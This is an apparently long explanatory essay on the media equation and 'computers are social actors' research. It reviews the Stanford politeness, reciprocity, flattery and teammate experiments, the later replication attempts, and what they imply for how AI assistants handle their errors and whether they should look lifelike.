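# The media equation: whether people treat computers as social actors, and what follows for apologies and lifelike design in AI assistants

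## What the media equation claims

The media equation is the claim that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass summarized it in *The Media Equation* (1996) as "media equal real life". In their account, people apply rules for dealing with physical objects when they flinch at something on the screen flying toward the camera, and rules for dealing with people when they soften their criticism of a computer because that same computer prompts them for it. Reeves and Nass treated these as the same kind of reaction and regarded both as ordinary.

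Reeves and Nass were professors in the Department of Communication at Stanford University. According to Paul Dourish's review of *The Media Equation*, they had been working separately, one on how viewers respond to television and film and the other on how users respond to computers, before they combined their work in a project called Social Responses to Communication Technologies. Nass understood how computers worked. The notice for his 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, lists a mathematics degree and a sociology doctorate from Princeton, and several years at IBM and Intel designing graphics and database algorithms.

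Drawing on thirty-five studies, Reeves and Nass wrote in 1996 that the media equation held for every group they had tested, from children to technology experts. It held even with simple equipment and for people who knew better. They allowed that people can decide to treat a screen as a mere tool, or keep reminding themselves during a horror film that it's only a movie. But this takes effort, and people tend to stop when they are tired or distracted. The claim is therefore about what people do by default, when nothing prompts them to stop and think.

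Most of the argument about AI assistants depends on a narrower version of the media equation called "computers are social actors" (CASA), which keeps the part about computers and social rules but leaves out television, pictures and the physical side. Strictly speaking, CASA is a research programme in which researchers take an established finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and rerun the experiment. Using this method, the Stanford group reported that people were polite to computers and liked the ones that flattered them. The standard reference is a 1994 conference paper by Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 paper on how people talk to chatbots, quotes its conclusion that the "human-computer relationship is fundamentally social". *Talking body*, a study of voices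 and bodies in artificial agents, derives CASA from the 1996 book, but Nass was already using the name in his 1992 talk.

The publisher, CSLI Publications, describes dealings with new media as "identical to real social relationships". Lombard and Xu, two communication researchers who want to extend the theory, claim only that people treat computers in some of the ways they treat humans (*Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, 2021). This weaker claim fits the evidence better. In the Stanford politeness experiments, every participant worked with a computer, and none had a human tutor for comparison. Results that follow the human pattern suggest that people apply the same rule to computers, but don't show how strongly. Someone could be slightly polite to a computer and extremely polite to a colleague, and the experiment would come out the same way. Lombard and Xu also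 complain that the theory never came with explicit propositions for researchers to test and refine, which may be why people still disagree about what would count as evidence against it.

### Why it was a surprise

Reeves and Nass say that when they started, they believed something like this: people rarely mistake a screen for the real thing, the mistake is harmless, and age or education will cure it. Their book opens with examples that seem to fit this view. Preschool children say that the popcorn on the television will spill if someone turns the set upside down, which could be explained by their age. A novice grins and says hello to an animated dog on a new computer, which could be explained by inexperience.

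For the politeness studies, the researchers chose adults who used computers every day, many of whom wrote their own programs, because they considered such people the least likely to credit a computer with feelings. The computer was a black NeXT workstation with a black-and-white monitor, and the basic version displayed only text and buttons, without icons. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure from the original scripts and describes their wording in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The program called itself "this computer", never "I", and addressed the participant as "you", without using a name. It used no language that suggested a self or emotions. Heyselaar considers the original finding impressive because of this restraint.

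Some of the Stanford computers had voices, and Em Griffin's textbook chapter *The Media Equation*, named after the book, describes a pair that the researchers called Max and Linus, one bossy and the other timid. It is not very surprising that people find a personality in a computer with a human name, so the plainer computers provide stronger evidence for the claim.

The participants were experienced computer users by the standards of the early 1990s, when, as Heyselaar points out, daily use mostly meant email and word processing. They knew that computers lack feelings, but a computer that taught them facts, marked their answers and then praised itself would have been new to nearly all of them.

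After the first politeness experiment, Reeves and Nass told the participants what they had predicted. All of them confidently replied that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. The researchers believed they were sincere and concluded that they had been polite without being aware of it. If people are unaware of their own social responses to machines, surveys and interviews can't establish whether they have them.

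Discounting people's denials that they treat computers socially could also make the theory impossible to disprove, but the design of the experiments guards against this. The groups had the same session on the same kind of machine and differed only in whether they gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them or somewhere else. Equal ratings would have counted against the theory, whatever participants said afterwards. Heyselaar's rerun of the experiment found equal ratings.

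### Behaving, believing, liking

A woman cooking dinner asks her smart speaker to time the pasta for nine minutes. A voice confirms the timer, and she says "thanks".

Her "thanks" is a social response, meaning behaviour toward a machine that follows a rule people normally keep for each other. Few people thank a wind-up timer, for example. A recording would capture this behaviour.

A cook who thanks her smart speaker would probably laugh if asked whether it was pleased. If she believed it was, that would be anthropomorphism, which *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) defines as ascribing humanlike traits, such as inner mental states, to things that are not human. Reeves and Nass were firm that anthropomorphism is rare and is not the basis of the media equation. On their account, people can thank a device without believing that it has a mind.

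The early papers use "anthropomorphism" where a later author would write "social response". In the summary of his 1992 talk, Nass wrote that people who knew computers well "exhibit anthropomorphism", though his experiments had measured behaviour. By 1996 he and Reeves were using the same word for a mistaken belief.

Treating a device socially is different from liking it. Someone may thank a smart speaker even though it mishears her twice a week and she is close to getting rid of it, and she may be very fond of a cast-iron pan that she has never spoken to. Liking is easily confused with CASA because researchers so often use it as their measure. Griffin describes an experiment in which people liked a flattering computer better than a critical one. The social response was that the flattery affected people as it would have coming from another person. A high liking score alone would not prove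 that a response was social.

Behaviour and belief are hard to separate in practice. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who treat AI as a social actor without noticing from those who do so knowingly, because they believe it has human characteristics. They define mind attribution as treating an agent as having mental states such as knowing, wanting, feeling or judging, and they score chat messages for it. One phrase that counts is "What do you think?", addressed to the assistant, but a person could type that out of habit. When Yan and colleagues left out messages asking for the assistant's view, the two user characteristics that had raised attribution most kept only about half their effect. The users in the study were language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) playing a part, so the results are weak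 evidence about people. They do show that findings can depend heavily on whether a researcher interprets a polite phrase as a belief.

### Cues, and the look of being alive

The speaker has some feature that the wind-up timer lacks, and that feature prompted the "thanks". Researchers call it a social cue, which can be language, a voice, a face, a movement or anything else about a machine that can set off a social response. Lombard and Xu distinguish the cue from the signal, which is the meaning the observer reads into it. In the kitchen, the voice is the cue, and the cook's impression that the speaker was paying attention is the signal.

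Cues also differ in strength. Lombard and Xu count a face, eye gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape as primary cues, and they expect any one of these to be enough to evoke a social response. They count size, motion, a machine-sounding voice and the use of language as secondary cues, none of which is enough alone. This ranking seems inconsistent with the original experiments, where language was almost the only cue the computer had. But Lombard and Xu also treat responsiveness as sufficient alone, so on their scheme the NeXT machine would have had its effect because it appeared to react to each person's answers. The computer was not actually adapting to them, since every participant got the same facts in the same order, whatever they had told it about their own knowledge.

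Movement can create animacy, the impression that an object is alive or acts by itself. Animacy can occur without anthropomorphism, since few people attribute human thoughts to a moth even though it is plainly alive. But animacy easily leads to anthropomorphism. Lombard and Xu cite a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people read intentions into simple shapes moving about a screen. Lombard and Xu add that people do the same with automatic doors that open at different speeds. If the kitchen speaker swivelled toward the cook whenever she spoke, it would seem somewhat more animate even if its dialogue stayed the same.

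### What hangs on it for an assistant

Reeves and Nass wrote partly for designers. They argued that people are already experts in social life, so a machine that follows social rules needs no manual. They also argued that when a machine breaks a social rule, users take offence rather than diagnose a fault. In one interface project they describe, a bug made an on-screen character vanish, and the designers found that users were upset because they thought the character was angry and had walked out.

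An AI assistant gives people far more to react to than a black-and-white NeXT computer did. It answers in full sentences, calls itself "I", and often has a voice. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects CASA to apply to chatbots partly for that reason, though this is an expectation behind the study, not one of its findings. Designers have relied on the same expectation for years. Heyselaar thinks it fair to say that most research on conversational machines, and most of their commercial use, rests on CASA. Her examples include customer-service chatbots, robot tutors and virtual therapists.

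If the claim holds, designers can draw on psychologists' long study of how people apologise to one another and how another person's presence affects a conversation. Those findings should carry over to machines, at least in outline. If the claim fails, designers have to test each finding again on the machine they are building. The rules might also carry over only to some machines, or only weakly. Then it would be true that people treat computers like people, but this would not much help someone choosing the wording of an error message.

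The media equation raises two design questions for AI assistants. The first is how an assistant should respond to its own errors. If it books a train for the wrong day, should it apologise, react as a person would, or simply fix the booking? People would expect a human assistant to say sorry, probably to explain, and perhaps to look mortified. The second is whether an assistant should be a plain box on a shelf or have eyes, a head that turns, and a body that moves about the room. The media equation does not clearly favour either form. Reeves and Nass found that adding a voice made people no more polite to a computer than plain text had, which suggests that people may already treat the box as socially as they would a more lifelike machine. But Lombard and Xu cite a large body of research in which machines with more social cues drew stronger responses.

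## The original experiments: testing social rules on computers

Reeves and Nass break the CASA method into seven steps, most of which adapt an existing psychology study. The researcher takes the social rule the study states and replaces one of the people in it with a computer. The rule that people like those who flatter them, for example, becomes the prediction that people like computers that flatter them. The researcher then makes the same substitution in the study's procedure, so a tutor who praised students becomes a computer that praises them. Finally, the researcher runs the experiment, analyses the results by the original standards, and works out what they mean for designers and for theory.

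The hard part of testing a social rule on computers is choosing the computer equivalent of a human situation. Someone who talks to a tutor and then to a stranger has dealt with two people. It is much less obvious that someone who uses one computer and then moves to an identical one has dealt with two separate social actors, but the politeness experiment depended on people behaving as if they had.

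### The politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass illustrate the social rule with Ed Koch, the New York mayor who liked to ask crowds "How am I doing?" Most people will say he is doing fine if Koch asks them himself. They may be less kind if a newspaper pollster calls with the same question. If Koch first says he thinks he is doing great, disagreeing with him is even ruder.

Reeves and Nass therefore made two predictions about computers. People should rate a computer more highly when it asks for the rating itself than when a different computer asks. Their ratings should also vary less, just as nearly everyone gives the mayor the same polite answer while the pollster hears the whole range of opinion.

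Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published a full account in 1999 as *Are people polite to computers?*, and Heyselaar describes each stage of the experiment. Thirty Stanford undergraduates worked at the computer one at a time. According to the cover story, the computer would teach them facts from a stock of a thousand, showing fewer on topics they already knew well. The program then displayed 20 facts about American culture. One was that 43 per cent of American teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, participants marked on a three-point scale how much they already knew about it. The researchers wanted people to feel that they were interacting with the machine and not just reading from it.

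Participants then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, supposedly selected at random from 5,000. One asked what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. The questions had no objectively correct answers, though participants believed they did, and the researchers had decided in advance to mark the same eight "right" and the same four "wrong" for everyone. This kept differences in scores from affecting the results, since a student who has just done well on a test may feel generous toward the tutor.

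Next, the program gave the mark for each question in turn and praised its own teaching. When an answer was "correct", it said that the computer had supplied very useful facts and concluded, "Therefore, this computer performed extremely well." After a dozen rounds, participants could have had little doubt that a favorable rating would be the polite one.

The researchers treated the three groups the same until the evaluation. Ten people then answered the evaluation questions on the computer they had been using, ten on an identical computer in the next room, and ten on paper. Participants rated how well each of 21 adjectives described the session. Twelve concerned the teaching, including "competent", "helpful" and "warm", and nine concerned the marking, including "accurate", "fair" and "polite". The researchers combined each person's 21 answers into one score for how positive they were.

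Heyselaar gives the original averages as 5.6 out of 10 for people who stayed at the same computer and 4.5 for those who moved to the other one. The gap of about one point was large because scores varied little within each group. Which computer people used accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in the scores. With ten people in each group, that corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 1.6, meaning that the two averages were about 1.6 standard deviations apart.

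To test whether the ratings were more alike, the researchers calculated how widely the ten people in a group disagreed about each adjective. The average spread was 2.0 on the same computer and 2.5 on the different one, which fits the idea that people were polite on the first and frank on the second. Ratings can also bunch together near the top of a scale, but an average of 5.6 leaves plenty of room. A more serious problem is that the researchers treated the 21 adjectives as separate pieces of evidence, although the same few people rated all of them. Someone feeling generous would have given higher ratings on most of the list, so the difference in spread is weaker evidence than it seems.

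In their book, Reeves and Nass describe a version with 22 people, 22 adjectives and a second computer on the other side of the room. People who stayed at the same computer rated it higher on 20 of the 22 adjectives than people who moved to the second one did.

### Were they being polite to the computer?

Colleagues offered Reeves and Nass other explanations, including that participants had guessed the purpose of the study and behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. But when the researchers asked, no participant had guessed that the study concerned politeness or that the number of computers mattered. They all thought it was about how people learn with computers.

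A better objection is that people were being polite to the programmer, who might have feelings about the program. Reeves and Nass replied that no participants reported thinking about the programmer, but this is weak evidence given their view that people are unaware of their own social responses. Their stronger reply was that participants who used two computers all assumed the same person had programmed both. If the participants had been polite for the programmer's sake, they should have been polite to the second machine too, and they weren't.

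The researchers also worried that the position of the second computer had lowered the ratings people gave on it, so they tried a paper questionnaire. Answers on paper were less favourable and more varied, like those on the second computer. But people may answer differently on paper. Heyselaar notes that the original paper conceded this, and left the paper group out of the 2023 rerun. Another thirty people took part in a version with voices, where a different voice on a different computer asked for the rating, and the pattern was the same.

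All these variations leave one rival explanation open. People who stayed at the same computer answered the questions on a screen where they had repeatedly read that the computer performed extremely well, while the others moved to another machine or to paper. The first group may have given higher ratings because the praise stuck in their minds, not because they felt obliged to agree with it. Testing a computer that criticised itself would help to separate the two explanations. Politeness should still raise the ratings, just as a polite guest contradicts a host who apologises for the cooking, whereas echoing the screen should lower them.

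On either explanation, people's opinions of a product will be too favourable if the computer that has just demonstrated it also collects them. Reeves and Nass therefore advised companies testing their products to collect opinions on a second machine or a paper form. Apps that ask for a star rating at the end of a session go against this advice.

### Returning favours and confidences

Being polite in a questionnaire takes little effort, so B. J. Fogg, then at Stanford, and Nass wanted to know whether people would do some work for a computer. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), they borrowed the human rule that people should help those who have helped them.

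The 76 participants did two seemingly unrelated tasks. In one, a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the other, participants compared colours on the screen, supposedly to help the computer build a palette that matched human perception. They could do as many comparisons as they liked, and the number they did measured how willing they were to help. Half of each group did the comparisons on the computer that had run the search, and half used an identical one.

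Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who moved to another. They also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds against 60, and reported being happier. If good help had simply put people in a generous mood, those who moved should have carried that mood to the next computer. Instead, participants behaved as if they owed the favour to the particular computer that had helped them.

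Fogg and Nass also say that the grateful participants did better work, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured quality by the number of correct comparisons, which was 4.47 for people who stayed and 3.19 for people who moved. However, people who stayed made nearly twice as many comparisons. If the counts cover everything each person did, about 41 per cent of their answers were correct, against 54 per cent for those who moved. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that grateful participants made more effort, but not that they did better work. Some of the published test statistics also don't match the significance levels printed next to them, so the averages are the safest part of the paper to rely on.

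The experiment also found retaliation. People who had received mediocre results and stayed with the same computer made more mistakes on the colour task and were in a worse mood than people who did the task on a different computer. Fogg and Nass suggest that after a poor performance, a system could bring in a different agent for the next task, so that users don't carry the grudge over. This early advice on how a machine should respond to its errors does not involve an apology.

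People exchange confidences as well as favours. Moon (2000), *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether consumers would reveal personal information to a computer that first gave some information about itself. The computer stated facts about its own hardware, in the third person, before asking its question. People revealed more to this computer than to one that only asked questions. The order of the questions also affected how much they revealed, and in a further experiment the exchange influenced how people later behaved towards the computer.

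In Moon's version of the rule, the computer's part differs greatly from a person's. Two people who admit disappointments to each other both take a risk, but a computer that gives its specifications risks nothing and also reminds the user that it is a machine. People still opened up, which suggests they were following the form of the exchange and paying little attention to its content. It could also mean that a few friendly sentences make a nosy question feel less abrupt, whoever or whatever is asking.

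### Flattery

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports a flattery experiment in which 41 people played a guessing game with a computer. Miura and Nittono describe the game in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed which animal it was. If the guess was wrong, the player typed in a new question to help the computer do better next time.

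Some players then got a compliment on their question. The researchers had told one group that these compliments reflected the quality of their work (sincere praise) and another group that they did not (flattery). A third group got neutral feedback.

Flattered players felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated both the session and the computer more highly than players who received neutral feedback. They responded much as the sincerely praised players did, although they knew the compliments had nothing to do with their questions. Griffin's *The Media Equation of Byron Reeves & Clifford Nass* compares the flattering computer with a critical one, but the published comparison was with neutral feedback, which makes the result more impressive because almost any computer would be more likeable than a critical one.

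The flattery experiment is still weaker evidence for the media equation than the favours experiment. A pleasant message, such as one in a fortune cookie, can cheer people up without their treating its source as a person, and people in a good mood tend to rate everything more highly, including themselves. Miura and Nittono, at Hiroshima University, later ran a similar animal game with sixty students and added a computer that criticised its players. Compliments left players calmer, but they didn't like the complimentary computer any better than the neutral one. Criticism lowered liking from about 4.6 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. Neither compliments nor criticism changed how much extra work people agreed to do for the computer.

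### Teammates

One of these experiments produced a result that went partly against the human pattern. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) drew on social psychologists' findings that two things make people feel they belong to a team. One is a shared label, such as a team name on a badge, and the other is a shared fate, where each member's reward depends on how the whole group does.

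The 56 participants, all undergraduates, worked on the Desert Survival Problem, in which they imagined being stranded and ranked twelve items by usefulness. The items included a flashlight, a loaded pistol, two quarts of vodka and a cosmetic mirror. Each participant ranked the items alone, discussed them with a computer that gave its own ranking and a comment on each item, and then ranked them again. The computer's ranking was a rearrangement of the participant's own. If a participant put an item second, for example, the computer put it fifth, so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement.

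Nass and colleagues varied team labels and shared evaluation separately. They assigned half the participants to a "blue team" with a "blue computer" and made the others "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Within each group, they told half that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer and the other half that only their own work would count.

Shared fate affected every measure. Participants who expected the same evaluation as the computer felt more like part of a team, considered the computer more similar to themselves, and thought its information was better and friendlier. They also changed their behaviour, moving their final rankings closer to its suggestions. The published statistics imply an effect size of about 0.9 for the change in rankings and between 0.6 and 1.4 for the attitudes.

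The team label showed no sign of an effect on any of the seven measures. Nass and colleagues argue that their sample wasn't too small and that the label wasn't too weak, since it was considerably stronger than those in many studies of human groups. They suggest that a label might also have no effect among people who know that their results don't depend on each other. That is possible, but the same paper cites an experiment by Wilder in which team badges and a named room made people more open to influence from their teammates. Nass and colleagues had no group with human partners in their own study, so they couldn't tell whether the rule had failed to carry over to computers or wouldn't have held among people in this setting either.

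The effect of shared fate also has a less social explanation. A student whose mark depends partly on a calculator's answers has good reason to pay attention to them, even if she doesn't regard the calculator as a colleague. This may explain much of the change in participants' rankings, but it doesn't easily explain why they found the computer's comments friendlier.

### Voices and personalities

Nass and his colleagues also tested whether people would apply stereotypes to a computer because of its voice. In 1997 Nass, Moon and Nancy Green reported an experiment in which forty people used computers that spoke in recorded male or female voices. One computer taught, and another praised its teaching.

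Participants reacted differently to identical scripts depending on whether the computer's voice was male or female. They took praise more seriously from a male voice and found the evaluating computer less friendly when it had a female voice. They rated the female-voiced tutor as the better teacher on love and relationships, and the male-voiced one as better on computers. In their review of the programme, *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) put gender first among the human categories that people overuse with computers, and attributed this overuse to people applying social rules mindlessly.

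A recorded voice comes from a real man or woman and is a much richer cue than plain text, so people may have been judging the speaker. But listeners credited the speaker with knowing the subject even though he or she hadn't written the lessons. A designer who picks a voice for an assistant may bring in gender stereotypes too.

A computer can convey personality without a voice. In Griffin's account, the bossy Max and the timid Linus gave the same advice on the desert problem in different styles. Max's version was "You should definitely rate the flashlight higher", and Linus's was "Perhaps the flashlight should be rated higher?" Max always went first and expressed high confidence, while Linus went last and expressed doubt.

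The researchers used a psychological test to pick out students who were clearly dominant or submissive, then gave half of them a computer with a matching personality and half a computer with the opposite one. Students liked the computer that resembled them better and thought more highly of it intellectually, just as people tend to be attracted to others like themselves. This makes it harder to find a single best manner for an assistant, since dominant and submissive students preferred opposite things.

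### How much weight the results can bear

The politeness result comes from comparing ten people with ten others. With groups that small, a difference has to be nearly a full standard deviation to be statistically significant. When the true effect is smaller than that, an experiment detects it only if chance exaggerates it. The published effect size of 1.6 is therefore probably too high, even if people really were polite. Heyselaar calculated that a reliable test for a medium-sized effect, half a standard deviation, needs 64 people in each group. The other experiments were larger, with 41, 56 and 76 people, but these were split into three or four groups, so none came near 64 per group.

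However, the experiments support one another. They cover several unrelated rules, and most changed only one or two details. The politeness and favours experiments both relied on moving people to an identical machine, and in both, people treated the new machine as a different party. It is hard to see why they would do that if they regarded computers only as tools, since people don't feel differently about a hammer after swapping it for an identical one.

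The agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from several laboratories. Nass is an author of all of these experiments except Moon's, and Moon co-wrote others with him. Reeves and Nass also call an experiment successful when its result matches the human study. This makes it easy to treat a mismatch as a fault in the experiment, and it is unclear how many mismatches went unpublished. Even when the team label failed to have the expected effect, Nass and colleagues wrote that teaming up with a computer had the same effects as teaming up with a person.

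*The Media Equation* refers to "all people", but the politeness and teammate studies used undergraduates, and each of these experiments was a single visit to a laboratory. Reeves and Nass point out that the polite ratings covered a whole session, so they can't have been a momentary impulse like yelling at the television. But the teammate experiment lasted only about fifty minutes, and in the favours experiment the gratitude that Fogg and Nass measured amounted to less than two minutes of comparing colours. The students met the self-praising tutor program only once, so these experiments can't show whether someone who used the same assistant every day for a year would still be polite to it.

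## Whether the effect has held up

In 2022 Evelien Heyselaar, a communication researcher at Radboud University, repeated the politeness experiment. She calls her study the first direct replication, meaning it repeats the original procedure rather than only testing the same idea on a newer device. She gave 132 people the same lesson and test, followed by the same self-praise from the computer. Seventy-four then rated the session on the computer they had been using, and 58 on an identical computer in the next room. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7 out of 10.

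At Stanford, people who stayed at the same computer had given more similar ratings than those who moved. That difference did not appear here either, with an average spread of 2.2 for people who stayed and 2.1 for those who moved.

### What the numbers allow

The original effect size was about 1.6, calculated from the reported test statistic (t) of 3.5 and two groups of ten as 3.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10). Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.5 to 2.6. Heyselaar's effect size was −0.03, and her larger groups give an interval from about −0.37 to 0.31, which doesn't overlap with the original. Her result rules out an effect near 1.6 for the people she tested, and also the medium effect of 0.5 she planned her sample to detect.

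The study can't rule out a small effect. If staying at the same computer raised ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, a study of this size would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it. A reliable test would need nearly 400 people in each group. In the original experiment a standard deviation was about 0.7 points, so an effect that small would move a rating by about 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, which a company collecting opinions of its product could ignore.

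People who stayed at the same computer rated it 5.6 in the original experiment and 5.7 in the rerun, while the ratings from people who moved to the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. If people had simply stopped being polite to computers, the same-computer ratings should have fallen to about 4.5. Heyselaar raises a possibility that fits better. People now tend to assume that all devices are connected through the cloud, so her participants may have thought the first computer could access what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. But she didn't ask them about this, and comparing averages from students in two countries almost thirty years apart is risky. Students at Radboud may just be more generous with their ratings.

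Heyselaar also couldn't get the original hardware and used a modern Dell desktop. She tested only politeness, and says the other Stanford experiments need direct replications too. The quiz is another difference, though she doesn't discuss it. Facts about American teenagers and prom dates probably meant more to Stanford undergraduates than to students at a Dutch university, and people who don't care how they did on a quiz may not have much of an opinion about the tutor.

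### Did the effect wear off?

Heyselaar thinks CASA applies to new technology and fades as the technology becomes familiar. A computer that behaved socially was new to the Stanford students, but by 2022 desktops were ordinary office equipment. If she is right, people will also stop treating chatbots and robots as social actors once they get used to them, and she warns that this could happen within a generation.

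Reeves and Nass thought that the media equation held for everyone and could not fade. According to Heyselaar, they argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and that a few decades of computers couldn't have changed those brains. So if the effect was real in the 1990s and had gone by 2022, they were wrong about how it works.

Some evidence suggests that reactions to machines fade. Heyselaar cites studies in which children learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but lost the advantage after three weeks. She also cites a study in which people who chatted with the same chatbot for three weeks found it less likeable and less believable each time. Lombard and Xu describe an experiment in which people let a short robot come closer than a tall one, but this difference also disappeared over three weeks.

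However, most of this evidence concerns enthusiasm, and the politeness experiment measured something else. People tend to rate new things highly, but this would have raised everyone's ratings in the Stanford study, since both groups used the same unfamiliar kind of machine. It can't explain why one group's ratings were a point higher. If novelty had inflated the original ratings, the 2022 ratings should have been lower, but they weren't. Heyselaar's explanation requires novelty to make people treat a machine as a social being, not just like it more. That is possible, but studies of fading enthusiasm don't show it.

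### Politeness toward other machines

The studies done between the original experiment and the rerun offer another way to check the novelty explanation. Heyselaar says they tended to find the effect when the technology was new and tended not to when it was familiar. The studies that found it included ones on a talking car navigation system in 2005, a lost robot that asked people for help in 2016, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in 2020.

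The individual studies fit this pattern poorly. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002) reported that people were not polite towards small computers, which were newer than desktops. Heyselaar's example of a familiar technology from 2003 is a text chatbot, but the paper she cites, by Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, is about web and telephone surveys. They added pictures and voices to the surveys to see whether people would then describe themselves more flatteringly. Across three studies, each with more than a thousand people, they found one significant effect, which was very small.

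Two of the studies that Heyselaar counts as successes didn't find the key difference either. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) had 72 people rate their session on the same computer or a different one, and on the same website or a different one. Changing the website made a significant difference (effect size 0.49, with a wide confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.96), but changing the computer did not. Carolus and colleagues (2018) asked 108 people to try out a smartphone and then rate it on that phone, on another phone supplied by the researchers, or on their own. The ratings on the first two were almost the same. People gave harsher ratings when answering on their own phones (d = 0.57), which Carolus and colleagues put down to their feeling closer to their own device and so answering more honestly.

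The website result suggests why a rerun with desktops might fail even if people are still polite to machines. In the early 1990s it was natural to think that the computer itself had taught you. Someone who now reads email on a laptop, a phone and a library terminal probably thinks of the service as the same on all three. If so, Heyselaar's participants may not have felt they were talking to anyone new when they went next door and found the same program on an identical screen. A rerun could test this by keeping the machine and changing the program.

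The FORRT replication atlas, a database of attempts to repeat published studies, lists only one attempt for *Are people polite to computers?*, by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020, and marks it as failed. They used Pepper, a humanoid robot, which chatted for about a minute and a half with each of 107 students at the university of the German armed forces in Munich about topics such as favourite colours and pets. A hidden operator chose its replies. Then either Pepper, a different robot or a tablet computer asked each student what they thought of it.

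Students rated Pepper's likeability 3.05 on a five-point scale when Pepper asked them, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of these differences was significant. The gap between the two robots is in the direction politeness predicts and isn't tiny (d = 0.41), but politeness should also have made students franker with the tablet, and they weren't. The effect should also have appeared if it depends on novelty, since only five of the 107 students had ever taken part in a robot experiment. But a minute of small talk about pets gave them little to be polite about.

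An earlier experiment with a life-sized animated man on a screen gave CASA slightly more support. Hoffmann and colleagues (2009) found that people rated his competence higher when he asked them himself than on a questionnaire in the same room (d = 0.66), but they found no significant difference in friendliness, naturalness or dominance. With 63 people and four scales, one positive result could easily be due to chance.

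The main manipulation in the Stanford experiment was moving people to a different device. Doing so made no significant difference with computers in 2010, phones in 2018, robots in 2020 or desktops in 2022. Several of these studies were too small to detect a modest effect. But the lack of a significant difference with both new and old devices strengthens the suspicion that the original estimate was too high, and suggests that the effect was smaller to begin with than Heyselaar supposes.

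Some CASA findings other than politeness have held up better. Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise?*, gave people praise or criticism from a computer and found reactions similar to those that research on human conversation predicts. People who received criticism as text remembered more, were more motivated and thought the computer was more intelligent. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of customer-service chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style still made people feel more as if they were dealing with somebody, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. Replications often find smaller effects than the original study, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people had since got used to chatbots.

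Some recent papers still present the Stanford findings as settled. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) says the experiments showed that people favour a computer on their own team, although the team label had no effect in the 1996 study and only the shared evaluation did. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) is more careful. It reports new support for the media equation in people's immediate sense of control when they instruct a computer, but adds that habits from human conversation only partly carry over.

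### Experienced users

If social responses to computers depend on novelty, they should be strongest in beginners. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles tested this with flattery in 2004 and found the opposite. Experienced users reacted to flattery from a computer as people do to flattery from each other. They tended to believe it, felt better for it and thought the computer had performed better. Inexperienced users showed no such pattern. Most of the people the researchers had asked informally beforehand expected experienced users to be less susceptible, since they know that a computer is only a machine. Heyselaar lists this study among those that found no effect, although it did find one in experienced users.

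Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, then repeated the teammate experiment with sixty students, who worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included a computer. Again only the experienced users responded, and they enjoyed the work more in either kind of team than alone. But when the computer was on their team, they rated its information lower and moved their own rankings away from its suggestions.

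In the 1996 experiment, people who shared an evaluation with a computer moved their rankings toward it. Johnson and Gardner still counted the opposite result as support for the media equation, because people can be harder on a disappointing member of their own group than on an outsider, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. They may be right, but if following a computer teammate and rejecting it both count as social responses, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the theory. Dividing the students by experience also left only about ten people in each group.

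*Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011) followed the same people over time, which is the most direct way to see whether a social response wears off. Twenty-five people aged 55 to 68, nearly all women, talked to an animated exercise counsellor on their home computers every day for six weeks. At the end of each session they could report how many minutes they had walked the day before. The counsellor asked about half of them for this figure, and the others saw the question as plain text. Everyone wore a pedometer, so the researchers knew how far they had actually walked.

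People are reluctant to admit to a doctor that they haven't exercised, and Pfeifer and Bickmore looked for the same reluctance in people who reported their exercise to a program, either through text or to a character. In both groups, people were more likely to start a session after a day when they had walked more. Pfeifer and Bickmore had expected this link to weaken as people got used to the program. It had almost disappeared in the text group by the end, but it grew stronger in the group that reported to the character. Reports to the character were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 between reported minutes and pedometer steps, against 0.50 for text.

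This result suggests that familiarity weakens the social response to plain text and strengthens the response to a machine with a face. However, the two groups had only 13 and 12 people. The link also has an ordinary explanation, since people who feel well are more likely both to go for a walk and to sit down at the computer afterwards. Everyone had the same ten-minute conversation with the character before the question came up, so the two groups' sessions differed only in the last few seconds.

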